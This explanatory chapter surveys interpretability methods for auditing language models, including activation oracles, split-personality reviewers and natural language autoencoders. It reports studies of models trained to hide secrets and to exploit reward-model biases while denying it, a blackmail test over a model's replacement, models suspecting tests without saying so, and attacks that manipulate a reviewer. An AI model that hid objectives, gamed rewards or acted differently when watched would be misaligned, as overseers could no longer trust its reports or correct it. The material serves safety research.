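The logit lens and the autoencoder produce lists that somebody still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about activations directly. Their activation oracle is a kind of activation decoder, the general name for a language model that puts another model's activations into words. It starts as a copy of the model that it will examine. An audit has four steps:

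1. The auditor runs the model under examination on a prompt and saves the activations from a layer about halfway through, one vector for each word or word fragment.
2. The auditor writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer, a row of question marks that serve as placeholders, one for each saved vector, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. When the oracle processes this prompt, the program adds each saved vector to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer.
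4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the saved vector, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The added part is always as long as h, so the oracle can handle vectors of very different sizes from different layers. The formula also discards the length of v and any information it carried. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead of adding to it, the activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

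Fine-tuning teaches the oracle to use these vectors. It changes only an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that one can switch on or off. The training data consist of a million examples of three kinds:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle receives activations from a passage of web text or conversation and has to write the words that came just before or just after it. Any text can supply such examples, so nobody has to label them.
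- In 336,000 examples, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text, for instance whether a statement is true or a film review is positive. The answers come from existing labelled datasets.
- In 64,000 examples, it answers questions about the instructions that a chat model received, such as what tone the assistant should adopt.

All the oracle's training activations came from the original model, so none came from a model with a planted secret. The oracle also learned only from questions with known answers, so its use in an audit depends on whether what it learned transfers to other questions.

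When the prompts were direct demands for the secret, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal technique. It scored 59 per cent on the hidden instruction, compared with 52, and also beat the earlier internal techniques on the user's gender. The figures for the word are not perfectly comparable, because Cywiński and colleagues averaged over three secret words, while the oracle was tested on 20.

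The oracle clearly outperformed text-only methods only on the secret word, and even there it failed about four times in five. On the hidden instruction, the text-only method of having the model continue a user's message scored 97 per cent, while the oracle scored 59. On the gender, the oracle did at least as well as the text-only methods, but those were already close to perfect. The oracle's main practical advantage is that the auditor only has to ask a question, whereas the earlier internal techniques needed a separate procedure for each kind of secret.

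An oracle might also succeed by reconstructing the words in the prompt instead of reading anything deeper, an objection that matters even more in audits of real models. To limit this possibility, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. For three open models, the oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a copy without oracle training. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 per cent of the time. The open models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly, so the oracle failed to report most of what they could state. But the open models did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form, which suggests that their knowledge of the facts was fragile.

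Oracles rarely express uncertainty because their training doesn't teach them to. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's activations contain information about whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this. Ordinary language models have the same problem. Better training data may help somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) used another language model to split the examined model's written reasoning in two and generate questions about the second half, then trained the oracle to answer them using activations from only the first. This modestly reduced how often oracles gave vague answers or invented details.

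### An oracle that learns not to report the secret

One might expect an oracle to read a secretive model better after training on that model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from the original model or from one of the secretive copies. All the oracles had the same training questions. The table shows how often they found the secret of models that gave hints readily and had trained only on the game:

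| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Training on any secretive model made the oracle worse at finding secret words, especially the one present throughout its training. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still find "moon" but gave "leaf" a low probability, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. For models that strictly refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

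The oracle's answer did not reveal the secret word, although a linear probe on one of its late layers could still identify the word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. The adapter's changes to the oracle's middle layers seem to have kept the word out of the answer, because switching those changes off in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. In effect, the oracle had acquired latent knowledge of its own, so an auditor who relied on its answers would need a second method to find what those answers omit.

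Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot in Cywiński and colleagues' word models and in small models with a planted preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on one model with the food preference usually missed that preference in other models, even if they had acquired it through a different training method, but it could detect the fixation on submarines.

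Their explanation starts by splitting the activations for a prompt x into two parts:

a(x) = m + d(x)

Here m is the model's average activation, which is the same for every prompt, and d(x) is what distinguishes this prompt. The oracle's training questions are about the text of the prompt, so the right answers depend only on d(x). An oracle that described m would always be wrong, so it learns to ignore m. If the model has a secret, traces of it appear in every training example but never affect the right answer, so the oracle learns to ignore them too. An oracle trained on the original model, which has no secret, has not learned to ignore these traces.

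Fornasiere and colleagues call this a simplified intuition, but it fits the pattern of failures. If it is right, oracles are most reliable for habits a model acquired in an identifiable round of fine-tuning, because the developers then have an earlier version without the habit. A habit that arose during pretraining, or gradually over several stages, may leave no such version. The experiments tested the worst case, in which the model used to train the oracle already showed the habit in full. It is not known how well an oracle trained on an early version of a model would read a much later version.

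### A second persona in the same model

An activation oracle reads a model from outside, but Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained the model to report on itself, using an adapter that stays off while the model answers the user. The auditor then turns the adapter on and adds a marker and an instruction to review the answer. The model responds as a second persona, writing a review that ends with "pass" or "fail". The program removes the review before the conversation continues, so the persona cannot affect what the user sees. Developers can therefore make the persona as suspicious as they like without making the main model less useful.

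It is hard to find training reviews that don't merely teach the persona to imitate an outside reviewer, which would be another kind of human simulator. Dietz and colleagues gave the main model the same task with two instructions, one neutral and one that invited misconduct. For example, the model might be asked to review a user's essay, either with no further guidance or with orders not to upset the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews. It was given both instructions and both answers, so it had more evidence about why the model had answered as it did than a reviewer given only one answer. The final dataset contained 28,321 examples from six models on 11 topics, including flattery, fabricated statistics and attempts to gain influence.

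The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a planted hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores their answers. This Llama had learned about invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. It exploited these biases and had learned to deny doing so. Half the answers in the test exploited a bias.

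| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Other answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The secretive model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The persona, adapter off while it reads the conversation | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The persona's training examples included none of the invented biases, and in this configuration the examples came from an ordinary Llama that had never learned about those biases. The persona's knowledge of them must therefore have come from the secretive model's weights. The persona sometimes named specific biases even without a conversation to review, for instance that the model asks for tips in German.

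The score of zero applies only to asking the secretive model to review its own answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which introduced this kind of test, three teams uncovered a model's hidden objective by other methods, including searching the training data, questioning the model and inspecting sparse autoencoder features.

It is less clear whether the persona reports why the model wrote a particular answer. The persona has learned about the biases and can read the answer, so it might recognise a suspicious mention of a country's population as any informed reviewer would. The last row of the table is relevant here. With the adapter off during the conversation, the persona has access to exactly the activations that the main model computed while answering. In the more accurate version, the adapter is on throughout, so the model recomputes those activations and they come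 out slightly different.

Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from surface clues by swapping the instructions in the test data, so that answers written under the neutral instruction appeared with the one that invited misconduct, and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained to review its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained to review a Qwen model's answers. Gemma has no access to Qwen's intentions, so the researchers attribute 4.5 points of the larger drop to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that surface clues matter equally in both sets of answers.

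The persona failed in several other ways:

- It was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included that topic. The researchers suspect that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to report.
- It sometimes described a misdeed accurately but then argued that it was legitimate and ended with "pass".
- An automated attacker that targeted the persona needed about four attempts to manipulate it into approving a harmful answer. Adding a short warning to the review instruction protected a Qwen model in 50 further attempts but did not help a Gemma model.

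### Knowledge that nobody planted

The way the experimenters planted the secret partly determines how far these results extend to knowledge from ordinary training. An oracle trained on an original model found the secret word 94 per cent of the time in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment and 21 per cent of the time in Karvonen and colleagues' test. The two experiments used different underlying models, prompts and amounts of unrelated training data, so neither number measures how well oracles work in general.

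*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) examined this problem with 61 small models and seven training methods. Interpretability techniques could identify a planted habit much more easily under some training methods than others, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model showed the habit. The habit was often harder to identify in models that acquired it during a more realistic training process than in those that acquired it afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that such models also keep their general abilities and that their activations and written reasoning still look natural.

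Some models withhold knowledge that no experimenter planted. Chinese developers train their language models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models 90 questions on such topics and compared the answers with a list of more than 1,500 facts. The models' answers were often false but sometimes correct, so the models must have known at least some of the facts.

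The smaller model revealed 26 per cent of the facts across ten answers to each question. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model. But fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

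The ranking of techniques only partly matched the one for planted secrets. Starting the model's answer for it and having it continue still helped. Having it continue a user's message, the best technique for all three planted secrets, made the answers less honest than using no technique. With this technique, the smaller model usually stopped after a few words, and the larger one wrote another censored answer. The researchers also found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped, and no technique eliminated false answers.

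Another problem with testing activation oracles on censored models is that the oracle may have learned the censored facts itself. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a small test in which an oracle examined Qwen's activations on three censored topics. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the text of the conversation did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its fine-tuning had apparently loosened the censorship. Its correct answers therefore don't show that it read anything from the other model. Planted secrets are better for testing whether an oracle reads activations, because an oracle built from the original model cannot have learned them.

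The censored facts are also easier to recover than the ones that motivated ELK. People have written about the Tiananmen Square protests, so the model learned the facts in words and the researchers could check its answers. The same is true of "gold" and a telegram. A model trained to withhold such a fact can already put it into words, so the auditor only needs to overcome that training. A predictor that has inferred from a robber's movements that the diamond is gone may never have learned to say so. None of these experiments tested whether an oracle or a second persona could translate such knowledge into words.

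## Reading Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken beliefs in an audit

Before releasing a language model, developers test it in invented situations where it could do harm. The results are a good guide to its behavior in real use only if the model does not think it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it. Nobody deliberately trains this suspicion into the model, so auditors have no record to check their guesses against.

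*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the evaluations, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have noticed the tests without mentioning them, or it may have recognised them only when asked. Its activations during the original interaction might show which.

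### Rebuilding an activation from words

Anthropic's auditors read those activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under examination. Each step of training works as follows:

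1. The unchanged model reads a text, and the program saves one activation vector h from a middle or late layer, scaled to a length of 1.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 word fragments.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. The program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

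The loss is thus the average of |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more probable if they lead to a smaller error. To report the result on a readable scale, the researchers calculate

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average activation. If guessing m every time gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the share is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

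Like next-word prediction, this training needs no labels, because the program already has the right answer. Here the answer is h itself, so nobody needs to know what h means. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't depend on the auditor asking the right question.

The same loss does not directly reward the verbaliser for writing true or even readable text. If it wrote "banana" whenever the text was in Russian, the reconstructor could learn the code and the error would be just as small. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

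Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this risk by first training both copies with ordinary fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the descriptions. This initial training alone explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from departing far from its earlier way of writing. The explanations are readable largely because of the initial fine-tuning, which also gave them whatever biases Opus 4.5 has about how language models think.

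### Tests on three Claude models

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and tested them on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 score on a classification task, for example, rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests show that training made the explanations more informative, but not that they contain anything beyond the text.

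The researchers checked whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The share of variance explained fell only a little, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, the system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single position. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers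 more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. This is evidence that the model used the information, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The best confirmation from outside the model came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

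### Signs of suspicion

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the explanations. They counted the model as aware in a response if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

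By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of the ten, it never mentioned a test in what it wrote. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was under 1 per cent.

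These percentages depend on the counting rule. If each explanation had a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a response with 50 explanations would have a 4.9 per cent chance of counting as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test more often than the NLA's explanations did, apparently because 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of words long. Even explanations for positions right next to the model's open remarks did not mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

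No one can observe the model's belief directly, so they changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Two of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They computed the difference between the activations for a prompt announcing a test and those for a similar prompt without the announcement, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
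- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

All the results went in the expected direction, so the explanations are hard to dismiss as noise. But the first and third checks changed the text that the model read. A decoder could have passed them by recovering that text and estimating how artificial it looked, without detecting what the model believed. The second check is stronger because it changed the activations directly, but it may show only that the verbaliser can detect the topic of testing, not a belief that the model is being tested. The two coding sessions illustrate the difference, since a model can help somebody design an evaluation without believing that it is in one.

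### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a task with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as the Llama model that reviewed its own answers through a second persona. The Haiku model had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models and had learned to exploit 47 of them. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting such biases.

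According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found an explanation describing this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA did not help auditors find more of the individual biases.

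The result depended on the choice of layer. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but one for a layer two thirds of the way through named only specific biases. The researchers had reason to choose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have this information.

It is also unclear where the information in the explanations came from. The NLA's training texts never mentioned the invented documents, but both of its parts began as copies of the secretive model, which had been trained on them. The verbaliser could have detected signs of a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied the rest from what was already stored in its weights. The explanations would still tell an auditor something true about the model's general objective, but not necessarily what the model represented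 while it wrote a particular answer.

### Reading the model or reading the prompt

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined this problem in earlier activation decoders. They used simple questions from previous tests, such as which currency a country uses. One decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, answered from the original model's activations, while an ordinary copy answered from the original text.

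For a third comparison, they trained another copy on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Question | Decoder with activations | Llama with the original text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
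| A food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The decoder's success is therefore no evidence that it read the original model's knowledge. The experiment shows that the decoder could have recovered the words "United States" and then supplied the dollar from its own knowledge, though it does not prove that this happened.

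To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues taught the original model facts about invented people, including made-up countries and foods. Decoders without this training never named the right country or food. The researchers then reversed the arrangement and taught the facts only to the decoder. The fine-tuned decoder gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, although a faithful decoder should have had nothing to report. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain part of this.

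Karvonen and colleagues answered this objection with the secret words and invented biographies, which their oracles could sometimes report even though neither the prompt nor the oracles' training contained them. In another test, they fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. To try to cancel out the prompt's effect, they ran each model and its original version on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle only the difference between the activations. The oracle could identify the subject of the bad advice roughly as well as an earlier technique that required more tuning.

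These results show that decoders can recover information that isn't in the input, but not that a given answer came from the activations. There is also no obvious way to apply the subtraction to evaluation awareness, because nobody has a version of Opus 4.6 known to lack that awareness on the same prompt.

NLAs have some protection against the objection. The verbaliser receives a single activation instead of one for every word, and the texts in its training were too long to repeat in full. Nobody asks it a leading question such as "Does the model think this is a test?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to draw its own conclusions, but they accept that it could in principle describe something that isn't in the activation.

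### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text. One explanation of a passage about Korean history included a royal chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely to recur at several neighbouring positions. Deleting a true statement from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements did not fall with training.

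The auditor can easily catch such errors by checking the text, but has no comparable way to check a claim like "the model suspects a test". The advice to trust repeated themes is based on statements about texts, and nobody has shown that it also holds for statements about what a model believes.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method meant to reduce the number of invented details. Given an activation from a sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild awards, a decoder may report only "an award ceremony" or may supply the wrong host. If the decoder also answers questions, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the activation or from misusing what it read. The method therefore uses one model to reconstruct the text from an activation and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction. Further training rewards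 reconstructions that preserve the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers.

On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.62 out of 1 on questions about details, up from 0.53 for the best earlier decoder. On medical summaries, it invented patients' names far less often. But more than a quarter of the Llama reconstructions from its best versions were highly repetitive, compared with about 1 per cent before the extra training. The comparison did not include NLAs. The method also rewards the decoder only for recovering the input. This makes reports about the text more accurate, but the auditor already has the text, and the decoder would earn no reward for reporting a suspicion that the text does not mention.

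### A model that marks its suspicions

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues built a model that provides the missing check. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed nearly all talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

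How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers under the standard prompt, 94 per cent when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and none when it was told that it was not.

The researchers then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. They used linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words by replacing the model's later layers with an averaged linear approximation. All three were built from the original Qwen, so they contained no information about the sign's meaning. The table gives ranking scores for the best version of each method, measured just before the model starts to reason, where 0.5 is chance.

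| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked on all four sets. Even the higher scores on the reasoning problems should be treated with caution, because the first word of those prompts alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. Qwen without oracle training reached a median of 0.58 when asked to read the activations, so the training added little.

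The experiment did not include NLAs, so it does not refute the findings on Opus 4.6, but it does show that similar methods can fail on a case its designers consider fairly easy. The test model also differs from Opus 4.6 in an important way, because its sign appeared mostly on questions that look like exam questions and rarely in situations like the blackmail test. Some failures may also have occurred because the methods had to predict a suspicion that might form only later in the answer.

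### Could the model have reported it?

If an auditor asks Opus 4.6 whether it had suspected a test, its answer may be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the question could prompt the model to reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie. It is also unclear whether language models can observe their own internal states at all.

The main evidence comes from concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, while the model runs, then asks whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The experimenter knows the right answer, and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes named the concept correctly, but the ability was unreliable and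 depended heavily on context.

A model may seem to detect an injected thought because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Suppose the injection raises the rate of "yes" from 5 to 40 per cent both for "Do you notice an injected thought?" and for "Can people breathe under water?" The model would seem to detect many injections without observing anything about itself. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B.

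This explanation does not fit every result equally well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports that models detected injections at moderate rates across varied prompts, with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the models answered as the assistant they had been trained to play, which suggests that the ability comes mainly from post-training.

A model might still detect only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass using clues in the input alone, and must require the model to represent its own states as well as the task. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and classifiers that read only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering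 with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. They conclude that the evidence does not establish introspection, which is a weaker claim than saying that models lack it.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of these experiments and repeats several of them on a wide range of models. It also examines how far models' answers depend on a trained habit of denying that they have mental states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. In his view, this generally weakens the case for real introspection but does not settle the question. The most plausible candidates for it are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders cannot examine those models' activations, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models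 really are different.

This makes the 45.5 per cent from the UK AI Security Institute hard to interpret. The clues that a situation is a test are in the prompt, so a model can answer the follow-up question correctly without remembering or observing any earlier suspicion. Such an answer would fail the first of Singh and colleagues' conditions. But Opus 4.6 can put the suspicion into words, because it sometimes does so unasked. Unlike the case of the diamond in the SmartVault, the model can already translate this belief into English, and the uncertainty is about whether it held the belief at the time.
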